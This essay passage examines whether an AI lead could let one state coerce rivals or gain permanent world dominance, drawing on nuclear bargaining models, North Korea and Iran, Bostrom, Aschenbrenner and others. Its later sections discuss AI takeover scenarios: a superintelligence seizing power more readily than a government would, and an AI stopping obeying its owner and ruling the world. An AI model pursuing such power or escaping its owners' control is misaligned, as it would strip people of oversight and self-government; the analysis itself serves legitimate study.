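The blockade may still succeed where bombing failed. It has reduced Iran's visible oil exports almost to zero, and inflation has reached about 90 per cent. Rigzone's *Trump Insists on Nuclear Deal before Lifting Hormuz Blockade* quotes Trump calling it "somewhat more effective than the bombing". A stronger AI system might have helped most by protecting ships from mines, drones and mobile missile launchers. If Iran could not disrupt the strait, the United States could keep up the blockade for years with much less harm to itself.

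### Demands on North Korea

North Korea has about 26 million people and an economy roughly a sixtieth the size of South Korea's. By common estimates from 2024 and 2025, it has about 50 nuclear warheads and enough material for up to 90. It has tested missiles with enough range to reach the whole United States, though it has not publicly proved that their warheads would survive re-entry into the atmosphere.

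Successive American governments have tried threats, sanctions and rewards:

| Period | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Freeze plutonium production | North Korea agreed in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 and 2003 |
| 2003–2009 | Abandon all nuclear weapons | It agreed in principle in 2005, tested a bomb in 2006, disabled part of its plutonium complex, then left the talks |
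| 2012 | Suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests, and enrichment at its main site | It agreed in return for food aid, but a satellite launch ended the deal within weeks |
| 2017 | Stop nuclear and missile tests | After Trump threatened "fire and fury", it tested its most powerful bomb and a longer-range missile |
| 2018–2019 | Complete denuclearisation | It made a general promise and paused long-range tests, but talks failed and it resumed those missile tests in 2022 |

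North Korea made most of its concessions in exchange for something, and it kept or later recovered the ability to build bombs. The 2018 pause in testing is the best evidence that coercion worked, because it followed a year of threats and much tougher sanctions. But Kim Jong Un had just declared his nuclear force complete, so he had less need for tests.

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, concludes that America's huge superiority has given it no noticeable ability to make Kim stop developing nuclear weapons. He thinks that before 1945 a state this weak would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. North Korea can deter an invasion without an ally because it has nuclear weapons.

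### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about winning. A crisis between nuclear-armed states is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept less risk gives way.

A state that has lost every battle can still raise the risk of nuclear war as long as its nuclear weapons survive. It can put them on alert, loosen control over them or fire one as a warning. Its willingness to do so depends on how much it cares about the outcome. Fearon considers it plausible that Kim cares more about staying in power than the United States, South Korea or China cares about removing him.

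Simple arithmetic makes the comparison more exact. Suppose a state gains v if it stands firm and its rival gives way, gains nothing if it backs down, and loses D if the crisis ends in nuclear war. If p is the probability of war, standing firm is worth (1 − p)v − pD on average. This is better than backing down as long as

p < v / (v + D)

If D is 100 for both sides, a state with v = 90 should stand firm until the risk reaches 47 per cent, while a state with v = 10 should give way at 9 per cent. These thresholds come from the earlier formula for a first strike, with the fixed cost left out and the terms rearranged to give the highest acceptable risk. If North Korea is the first state and the United States the second, North Korea wins the auction even though it has far fewer weapons.

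The threshold applies only to the risk still ahead, which makes these auctions hard to leave. If each day of a crisis carries a 2 per cent risk of war, five days carry a total risk of 9.6 per cent, so a state with a 9 per cent limit should not enter a crisis it expects to last five days. After four days without a war, however, it may believe that its rival will back down the next day. Staying one more day then carries only a 2 per cent risk, and the same reasoning can keep the state in the crisis for weeks.

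No leader knows these numbers, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much he cares. The formula therefore can't predict who will win a crisis, but it separates the factors an AI lead might change.

### What an AI lead could change

Only the ratio of v to D affects the threshold. The numbers below are invented to show how much each change matters.

| Case | v | D | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
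| United States today | 10 | 100 | 9 per cent |
| United States, expected losses cut by 80 per cent | 10 | 20 | 33 per cent |
| United States, expected losses cut by 89 per cent | 10 | 11 | 48 per cent |
| North Korea, told to give up its nuclear weapons | 90 | 100 | 47 per cent |
| North Korea, given a smaller demand | 20 | 100 | 17 per cent |
| North Korea, leader expects to be overthrown | 300 | 100 | 75 per cent |

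AI could help the United States most by reducing expected American losses, either by destroying North Korean weapons before launch or by intercepting them afterwards. In this example, the United States would have to avoid almost nine-tenths of the damage just to match North Korea's willingness to take risks. AI could also raise North Korea's losses, but a government that already expects a nuclear war to destroy it has little more to lose. Fearon similarly writes that new ways of harming a country's population would only add to the existing mutual threat.

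AI-driven economic growth would not change the ratio directly. Fearon argues that even enormous growth would not let a state take territory from a nuclear-armed opponent, because the opponent no longer needs to match that state's army to be safe. But growth could pay for the missile defences or sensors that reduce D.

The United States could also make North Korea less willing to run risks by asking for less, or by making compliance safer. Both depend mainly on diplomacy, and an AI lead could make American promises of safety harder to believe.

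The formula also helps explain why the United States attacked Iran. Without Iranian nuclear weapons, the worst likely outcome was a damaging war. If the loss from such a war was 5 instead of 100, a state with v = 10 would accept a 67 per cent risk of it. But being willing to start a war did not give the United States a way to make Iran comply.

### Other reasons for North Korea's safety

North Korea's conventional weapons, as well as its nuclear ones, protect it. Hundreds of its guns and rocket launchers can reach parts of Greater Seoul, where about half of South Korea's population lives. Fearon acknowledges that a conventional missile barrage could do the city terrible damage.

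This threat mattered before North Korea had a proven bomb. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for weapons, but negotiated instead. American commanders estimated that the first three months of a war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties.

North Korea also has strong allies. China fought for it in the Korean War and has had a defence treaty with it since 1961, and Russia signed one in 2024. But Russia's 2025 treaty with Iran contains no promise to fight. Iran had also lost many of its air defences to Israeli strikes in 2024, and it had a powerful neighbour that wanted to attack it. South Korea, by contrast, has usually feared an American attack on the North because the South would suffer most of the retaliation.

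These differences all make attacking North Korea more dangerous than attacking Iran, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. The two governments were also in different positions when the United States chose whether to attack, because Iran's progress towards a bomb was itself a main reason for the war. A state with no nuclear programme might have been safer than Iran.

The pattern also fits Iraq, which American-led forces invaded in 2003, and Libya, which NATO bombed in 2011, eight years after it gave up its nuclear programme. But the United States has had many non-nuclear adversaries that it never attacked. And Iran has repeatedly fired missiles at nuclear-armed Israel, so nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Fearon claims only that they make it extremely difficult to conquer a state or overthrow its government by force.

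### Reducing the damage or threatening the leader

A believer in a decisive AI advantage could reply that North Korea is safe only because the United States still expects to lose too much in a war. With about 50 warheads, North Korea would be much easier to disarm than Russia or China. A missile defence that could stop the few surviving warheads would also be smaller and cheaper.

North Korea could still hit Seoul or Tokyo with shorter-range weapons, however. If the United States valued those cities highly, D would remain large even with a perfect defence of American territory. If it did not value them highly, South Korea and Japan might refuse to let it use their bases, because hosting American forces can make a country a target, as Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours in 2026 have shown.

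The United States could also use AI to threaten leaders personally. Khamenei's death and the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, show that it can reach some of them, and it reportedly used Claude in the Maduro operation. Like other threats of limited harm, a threat to kill one man might be more believable than a threat to destroy Pyongyang. The person threatened would also be the one who decides whether to comply.

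But Khamenei's death did not make Iran comply, because his successor continued the war. The threat could be much more dangerous in North Korea. Fearon thinks Kim might launch missiles if he believed he was losing power, and the fear of being overthrown raises v in the formula. Giving up his nuclear weapons would not make Kim safer either, since the United States could then repeat the threat at less risk.

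AI might instead turn soldiers or citizens against their government. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests. He expects that nationalist resistance would harden if people suspected a foreign AI of writing the propaganda. Fearon considers it fanciful that an AI could quickly win over a huge majority of people.

A threat against Kim personally would be more likely to work if the demand were small, such as ending a particular arms sale, because he could comply and still keep the weapons that protect him.

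## Permanent dominance: Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Under permanent dominance, North Korea would have to do much more than end an arms sale. It would have to give up its nuclear weapons, never rebuild them and obey another government indefinitely, and so would every other state. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls the position that would let one actor achieve this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

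The definition describes what an actor can do, so an actor could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it. Whether an actor has the advantage also depends on its opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the ruler may need to be safe from future attacks. By that standard, Russia is not close to a decisive strategic advantage, even though it can devastate any country on Earth.

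The owner of such an advantage could use it to form a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could also form without conquest, and Pimpale gives the example of a treaty that puts all advanced AI under one international project and punishes countries that leave it. Only a singleton that one actor imposes on the rest would be permanent dominance.

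Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises Bostrom's argument for how a lead in AI could produce a singleton. The faster AI improves from roughly human ability to superintelligence, the larger the gap between the leading project and the next one. In several historical technology races, the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead. If the transition takes only weeks, a leader with that head start finishes before its nearest rival has begun. It can then use its superiority to stop anyone else from catching up.

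### Why an AI might use an advantage that a government would not

The United States did not try to rule the world while it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI in a similar position would be more likely to try. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which draws on his chapter, gives three of his reasons. Governments avoid large gambles, have to hold together factions that disagree, and face heavy moral, political and financial burdens, but an AI might have none of these problems.

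For example, suppose a government has 100 units of power and values power at its square root, so each extra unit matters less than the last. Its current power is worth 10 to it. An even chance of ending up with 200 units or nothing is worth about 7, so it declines the gamble. An AI that valued every unit equally would accept the same gamble if the odds were slightly better than even.

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would value power in that way. Its designers might make it cautious, and an AI that expected to grow stronger would have a reason to wait. The comparison with 1945 is also doubtful, because American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe even after an atomic attack. The United States may therefore never have had a decisive strategic advantage to use.

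The reason that applies best to a government is that a powerful AI might let it disarm its rivals without killing anyone. IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes failure very unlikely, from an overwhelming one, which also makes losses negligible. A government with only a decisive advantage might still prefer trading with China to fighting it. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it. A weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity might therefore give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but not a democracy, which would not use it.

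### Disarming every nuclear state

An American government would have to neutralise eight other nuclear arsenals. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of disarming each country, its chance of disarming all eight would be 66 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance overall, it would need a 98.7 per cent chance against each.

The attempts would not be independent, because an attack on one country would warn the others. If the United States disarmed China first, Russia would send out its submarines and mobile launchers within hours. The United States would therefore have to strike all eight countries at almost the same moment, or have a missile defence good enough to stop whatever the survivors fired.

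Even a state that surrendered its nuclear weapons under threat could turn to biological ones, which need much smaller facilities.

### The mathematics of a lead

The leader would also have to stay ahead in AI. How much a head start is worth depends on how AI capability grows.

If both sides follow the same path, with the follower L months behind, and capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead is a factor of two and stays that way however long the race lasts. Estimates from The Cipher Brief put the American lead over China at two to seven months, which at this growth rate is a factor of 1.4 to 3.4.

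Growth could also accelerate, because better AI speeds up AI research. A simple model of this makes the leader's capability at time t equal to 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The follower's capability is 1/(T − t + L), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

(T − t + L) / (T − t) = 1 + L / (T − t)

| Time left before T | Value of a four-month lead, accelerating growth | Value of a four-month lead, steady doubling |
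|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.33 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2.33 | 2 |
| 1 month | 5 | 2 |
| 1 week | About 18 | 2 |

A year before T, the lead gives a smaller advantage than it would under steady doubling. An observer then could easily conclude that the race was close and would stay close.

No real technology reaches infinity, so growth has to slow eventually. Suppose the leader's capability stops rising two weeks before T. It is then nine times as capable as the follower, but the follower catches up four months later. The leader is more than five times as capable for only two and a half months, and it has to stop the follower within that time to make its advantage permanent. That might be long enough for a cyberattack, but it is far too short to build the satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale wants for a disarming strike, which he expects to take two to five years.

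A leader's advantage widens if the follower grows more slowly. If the leader doubles every four months and the follower every six, perhaps because it has fewer chips, the ratio between them doubles every year. A twofold lead becomes a 16-fold lead in three years, even if neither side's growth speeds up. Those three years would give the leader time to build weapons, but also give the follower time to notice and react.

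These ratios measure AI capability rather than military strength, and an AI that is five times as capable does not produce five times as many missiles.

### Espionage and diffusion

In both models, the follower catches up only through its own work, but in practice it can also copy the leader. New technologies usually spread, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in a reply published with Grace's summary. A small group with a technical lead still does less research than the rest of the world combined, and it normally earns more by selling its technology than by hiding it. He calculates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The team would then be equivalent to a $10 trillion economy, which is still a modest part of world output. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

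A project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold jump to reach the same size. A project also might not have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armed forces or steal what it needed. Christiano replies that a company that rich would be more likely to lose its property to a government than to seize everyone else's.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford, also expect a slow takeoff to leave several powerful groups. Developers would license their systems to customers, and competitors would have time to finish their own.

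The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in 2019. He assumed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, without any sudden jump by one project. Since about 1800, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could probably have conquered them. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as 30 years did before, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. Leads of that length are common in the technology industry. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

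Kokotajlo later found that his argument had overlooked how a lead measured in time shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and the world produces 100 ideas a year, so the project is three years ahead. If the world begins to produce 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas. It could collect that many only if it produced a large share of all new ideas itself, but most projects get most of their ideas from published work. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible if, for example, one company did 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

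His example of the Soviet bomb may also understate the danger of theft. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after stealing bomb designs, but a thief with enough computers could run a stolen AI model immediately. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. However, IAPS points out that a shortage of computers could keep China behind even if it had the same models as the United States. If China could run only a fifth as many copies, it would have a fifth as many equally capable artificial researchers and hackers.

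### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might not have to attack anyone to get far ahead. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers whether one country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if AGI makes growth accelerate for long enough, the country that starts first keeps pulling further ahead. Davidson concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only if it tried hard to. Otherwise, trade and the spread of technology would let others grow too.

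Even very fast growth would take years to have this effect. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its economy every year, while the rest of the world grows by 10 per cent, would need nearly ten years to reach 99 per cent of world output. Accelerating growth could shorten that a great deal, but factories, mines and power stations would have to keep up with the software.

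Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, which could determine whether it achieves permanent dominance. Russia and China would have years to see that they were becoming irrelevant, while their nuclear weapons still worked. Those weapons might also protect them after they had lost the economic race, unless the leader had used its wealth to build an effective missile defence.

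The disagreement about permanent dominance is therefore partly a disagreement about growth.

| Author | Growth assumption | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The transition to superintelligence is short compared with the leader's head start, or accelerates steeply | One project could gain a decisive strategic advantage |
| Katzke and Futerman | An extremely rapid leap in military capability | A decisive military advantage, if nuclear deterrence also fails |
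| Kokotajlo | Progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, with one project doing much of the research | A decisive advantage is possible without a sudden jump |
| Davidson | Long-lasting accelerating growth, and little diffusion | One country could produce almost everything |
| Christiano | Gradual improvement, with ideas spreading as usual | Small groups do not get decisively ahead |
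| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Slow takeoff | Several powers remain |

Pimpale thinks current AI points towards a takeoff of months to years rather than hours to weeks, because large language models take a long time to train. He concludes that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than it seemed when Bostrom was writing. Automated research could shorten training, so current training times are weaker evidence about the later stages of a takeoff than about the beginning.

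### Enforcing obedience

A government that had disarmed everyone and secured its lead would still have to make people obey. The rule of thumb in American counterinsurgency doctrine is 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 160 million for a world of eight billion people. The world's armed forces have fewer than 30 million people on active duty.

The rule comes from a small number of past occupations and counts local soldiers and police as well as foreign ones. Rulers who can recruit local people need far fewer of their own. In the 1930s Britain governed some 350 million people in India with only about 60,000 British soldiers, because most of its soldiers, police and officials there were Indian. Britain left in 1947, partly because it could no longer count on them.

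Robots could reduce both the number of people needed and the dependence on local cooperation. It takes about four people working 40 hours a week to keep one guard post staffed around the clock. If a robot could do the job almost continuously, 40 million robots could replace 160 million people. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so an advanced economy could perhaps build 40 million robots. But the robots would have to handle crowds, buildings and sabotage without constant human help, and they would need repair and power in places where people were trying to destroy them.

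Surveillance has a different problem, because even an accurate system would miss some people. Suppose 10,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting to build a dangerous weapon. An AI system detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It flags 9,900 plotters and about eight million innocent people, and misses 100 plotters. AI could investigate the people flagged much more cheaply than human police could, and a ruthless government might not care how many of them were innocent. But the 100 undetected plotters might be enough to build a biological weapon.

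The ruler could make its task easier by letting other governments run their own schools, courts and police as long as they did not build nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Monitoring a few thousand sites with inspectors and sensors would take far fewer people than occupying the world. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice in daily life because it enforced only a few background rules.

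Iran's example suggests that even this limited kind of control would be difficult. After two bombing campaigns, neither the United States nor the inspectors knew where all of Iran's enriched uranium was. Large AI data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity, but the ruler would probably have to watch smaller and smaller ones. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year, a project that took 100,000 chips at first would take about 100 after ten years. Bostrom adds that cryptography could make centralised control harder.

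### Succession, coups and the ruler's own AI

A regime can be permanent only if its risk of losing power each year is extremely low. With a 1 per cent annual risk, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk has to be about one in 9,500, which is lower than any government in history has achieved.

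Bostrom gives reasons to think a singleton could be different. Bad governments often fall because other states invade them, overtake them or show their citizens a better way to live. A world government would have no such competitors. He suggests that with good enough surveillance and mind control, it might also prevent every internal challenge and become "perpetually stable".

AI could also prevent the change that comes when a ruler dies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals and build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, perhaps much longer. Human officials forget, reinterpret their orders and eventually die, whereas software can be copied exactly, and copies in different places can check one another for errors. A dictator could in principle leave instructions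 that AI systems would still be following long after his death.

That argument concerns what would be possible once a ruler had AI that reliably pursued the intended goals. It does not show that anyone is likely to get such AI. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, acknowledges that lock-in is among the weakest parts of the blog's case that this century could shape the very long run. The ruler would also have to write instructions that still made sense in situations nobody had foreseen. Letting successors amend them could allow the regime to change, but forbidding amendments might leave it unable to adapt to a new threat.

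Robot soldiers would make some coups harder and others easier. Rulers have often fallen because their troops refused to fire on a crowd. Robots would not refuse, but anyone who could change their instructions would control all of them at once. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee with a few hours' access to the AI, or officers who held it for a few days, could take over. The country that built the system might therefore gain little from it. Katzke and Futerman warn that an AI capable of defeating foreign powers would give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for American democracy to survive.

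One safeguard would be to limit what the AI will do for its owner. IAPS suggests that the United States could train its systems never to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. If this worked, it would prevent permanent dominance by the United States, which is one reason an American government might refuse to do it.

The AI might also stop obeying anyone. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can probably defeat its owner's too. Rendall and colleagues add that such a system might become the ruler of the world. The AI, rather than any state, could then hold permanent dominance.

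The fast growth that makes a lead valuable also makes this danger worse, because it leaves less time to test each new system. A careful leader would have to give up some of its lead. If it spent three months of a four-month lead on safety checks, it would be only one month ahead. In the accelerating model, its advantage one month before T would then be a factor of two instead of five.

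## How arguments that AGI is decisive move between the four claims

People who call AGI decisive rarely separate the four claims. They usually describe a series of events that begins with better AI and ends with one state in control, and their evidence is much stronger for the early events than for the later ones.

### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner's chapter in *Situational Awareness* has the fullest version. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to take military technology through a century of progress in less than a decade, and he draws these conclusions:

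| Conclusion | Claim it supports | Lead required | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's forces would beat a rival's as the Coalition beat Iraq's | Conventional victory | One to three years | The Gulf War |
| The leader could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent with few casualties of its own | Disarming strike | A couple of years | Better sensors, tiny drones, missile defence |
| The first superintelligences might be enough, even before wide deployment | Conventional victory, or coercion of leaders who fear for their lives | Months | Hacking, small drone swarms, biological weapons |
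| Rivals who know they have lost would accept American safety rules | Coercion without war | About two years | The nuclear nonproliferation regime |
| A dictator could lock in his rule | Permanent dominance, at least at home | Not stated | Robot police and soldiers, surveillance, lie detection |

The required lead gets shorter between the first conclusion and the third, although disarming a rival is a much greater achievement than beating its army. Aschenbrenner makes the shortest lead conditional on a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly build better ones. But he also becomes more certain, writing first that a lead "could" repeat the Gulf War, then that it "seems likely" to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and a few sentences later that "it would simply be no contest". The sentences in between list technologies that could defeat the deterrent, nearly all of them also qualified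 with "could".

His Gulf War comparison also overstates the role of technology. He writes that the Coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers, but it probably had more than three times as many troops.

### From better weapons to a disarmed rival

Aschenbrenner argues separately from his Gulf War comparison that a state with better weapons could defeat nuclear deterrence, so criticizing the comparison alone does not answer him. He proposes sensors that would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones that would slip into enemy territory and sabotage the nuclear forces there, and robot factories that would make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

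The proposals also have problems. Tiny drones might get into a garrison or a command post, but they would be of little use against a submarine on patrol. Aschenbrenner allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead of its rivals, which is hard to fit into a lead of a couple of years. As an example of successful missile defence, he says that defenders stopped 99 per cent of the 300 missiles in Iran's 2024 attack on Israel. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

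Hendrycks and colleagues are more careful, because they distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from one that cancels it, and name possible means to each. They are less careful when they explain how a state might gain the second kind. They write that if AI systems that do their own research produce a superintelligence, the outcome could be a strategic monopoly, but they do not say there which weapon would remove the rival's deterrent. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the American missile defence programme of the 1980s as evidence that an impermeable defence was not feasible. AI might make one feasible, but they would have to explain how.

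Mitre makes a much narrower claim, in testimony based on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. His "splendid first cyber strike" would completely disable a retaliatory cyberstrike. He says this would disrupt the military balance in "key theaters", which is closest to conventional victory. Amadori and colleagues cite Mitre and Predd's paper, together with Aschenbrenner's chapter, for a list of what advanced AI might provide, including cyberwarfare that could completely disable "retaliatory capabilities". Without the word "cyber", the phrase covers nuclear missiles too. Mitre's testimony does not describe disarming a nuclear power, but Amadori and colleagues are summarising other people's beliefs, and the broader wording may have come from Aschenbrenner.

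### From the power to destroy to obedience

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that they cannot win. They would accept limits on dangerous AI, and the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. This is better thought out than a bare threat because it gives adversaries a reason to expect safety after they comply, and a much stronger one than the Baruch Plan gave the Soviet Union.

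But Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how the plan would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence rather than start a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American rules, or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable losses. They add that Aschenbrenner assumed an American government would care about a safety regime, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in one.

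His precedent supports the opposite conclusion. He says the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to build the nonproliferation regime. But the Nonproliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when five states had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon describes nonproliferation as an interest the two superpowers came to share. The United States did have a decisive lead in 1946, when it proposed international control and failed to get it.

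Hendrycks and colleagues write that a strategic monopoly could leave rivals subject to one state's will, and compare the sole owner of a superintelligence with the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Spanish had far better weapons, but they also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. The Aztecs had no way of striking Spain. A modern state that had lost its nuclear weapons might be in a similar position, but one that still had them would not.

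### From being first to staying first

To show how a lead might grow, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, so that ten thousand copies would do the work of a million researchers. They assume that this would make AI progress only ten times faster overall, which allows for a great deal of wasted effort. A decade of progress would still fit into a year.

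Believers in the dominance doctrine expect such a lead to keep growing. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hopes that democracies might turn their lead into an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the United States won the Gulf War and its main rival, the Soviet Union, collapsed, but American superiority did not last.

A follower could also catch up by theft, as Aschenbrenner himself warns. He considers security at American AI companies so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms, or even a finished automated researcher, and says a less cautious thief might then reach superintelligence first. He uses this to argue for locking down the laboratories, but it is also a reason to doubt that the country leading at the start of the intelligence explosion will keep its lead.

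Mitre also objects in his testimony that adopting a new technology matters more than being the first to make the breakthrough, citing the history of military innovation as evidence. Superintelligence might be an exception if it could do most of the adopting itself, but that claim would need an argument.

Aschenbrenner's most detailed case for permanence is about a dictator's rule over their own country, and he mentions the dictator's power over other countries only in passing. A regime could be permanent at home and still share the world with other nuclear powers, so this part of his argument supports permanent dominance only if the dictator has already beaten everyone else.

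### A superior AI and a rival that stands still

In his last footnote, Aschenbrenner says there will be a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains "a sufficient physical advantage", such as missile defences or drone swarms. He realistically expects a rival to act before it falls too far behind. But the footnote is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the first superintelligences might be decisive before anyone deploys them widely. If they were, the physical advantage would matter much less.

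Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage or attack an American superintelligence project rather than wait passively for American orders. In one outcome they consider, the project stays under control but produces no superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Their case for deterrence by sabotage therefore requires only that rivals believe a strategic monopoly might be possible, even if it is not.

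David Tan, the finance researcher who wrote *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, leaves the second mover almost nothing. In his model, two countries compete to deploy AGI. V is its value and I the cost of deploying it. Here π is the probability that the AGI works as intended, and D is what each side loses if it causes a global catastrophe instead. The follower gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

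Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan concludes that even an enormous D would not discourage a country from deploying first. He uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which countries deploy despite an expected loss.

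When the race begins depends heavily on S, the follower's share. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, leading is better once V passes 2 if the follower gets nothing, 4 if it gets a quarter, and 10 if it gets 40 per cent. If the follower gets half, neither country gains by going first. Tan, citing Bostrom, sets S close to zero because he expects the first AGI to dominate in every field. He later calls this "established", although he assumed it rather than derived it. He also defines S as a market share, which does not measure a country's ability to defend itself or to retaliate.

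Tan's main result depends on both sides suffering equally from a catastrophe, and on the rival deploying anyway if a country waits. It does not depend on a share of zero. A cost that falls only on the leader would not cancel out, and Tan relies on this when he proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage. Sabotage by a rival would also fall on the leader alone. If the threat of it raised the leader's expected cost from 1 to 10, V would have to be ten times as high before leading was better. So a second mover that could still hit back would change the model's result.

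Tan contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND. In their model, both countries can hold back safely if the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since they model the choice before a race starts and he models a race already under way.

### One cause for all four claims

Someone who believes AGI would be decisive could accept most of these criticisms and still say they miss the point, because a huge acceleration of research and production could supply all the different capabilities that the four claims require. The same automated scientists would design the drones, submarine sensors, interceptors and surveillance systems, and robot factories would build them.

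This is a good reply to anyone who multiplies small probabilities. Suppose permanent dominance requires a state to disarm its rivals, make them obey, keep its lead and do all this before they can respond. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that one state alone gets a huge acceleration. Its chance of succeeding at each task is 80 per cent if it gets the acceleration and 1 per cent if it does not.

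Someone who judged the four tasks one at a time would give each about a 9 per cent chance, and multiplying these would give about 0.006 per cent for all four. The correct figure is about 4 per cent, more than 600 times higher, because the tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying the chances is the same mistake as treating the survival of each of 300 missile launchers as independent when one leak could warn all their crews.

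The defence is weakest on obedience, which is not mainly an engineering problem. If the chance of making rivals obey were 20 per cent instead of 80, the overall figure would fall from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Better persuasion or more precise threats might raise that chance, but Iran refused to comply even after losing its leader and much of its armed forces.

The example also assumes that only one state gets the acceleration. If China and the United States both got it a few months apart, the follower's automated scientists would be working on quieter submarines, better decoys and more secure networks. The leader's advantage would then depend on how much it could build and use within those months.

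Even a 1 per cent chance would be a serious risk if the result were permanent rule by a hostile government. Governments insure against less likely disasters. This is a reason to take precautions, but it does not show which ones to take, and some carry a small risk of enormous loss themselves.

### What a superintelligence could not do

Fearon's more basic complaint about arguments of this kind is that his opponent can invent an AGI power to defeat any countermeasure he thinks of. He calls such arguments "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, if someone proposes that AGI could build a perfect missile shield, Fearon answers that a rival could smuggle bombs into the country instead. The opponent can then reply that AGI would detect all the smuggling.

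He adds that such unlimited powers would not justify a race. If AGI could do anything that the laws of physics allow, nobody could safely trust their own government with it. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary.

The complaint works best against the vaguest parts of the case, because nobody can plan around them. Aschenbrenner mentions "remotely deactivating all the nukes" as something a new scientific paradigm might allow, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave room for "unknown unknowns". The complaint is weaker against a named method, such as a network of radar satellites that tracks missile trucks, because engineers can estimate what it would cost and how a defender might escape it.

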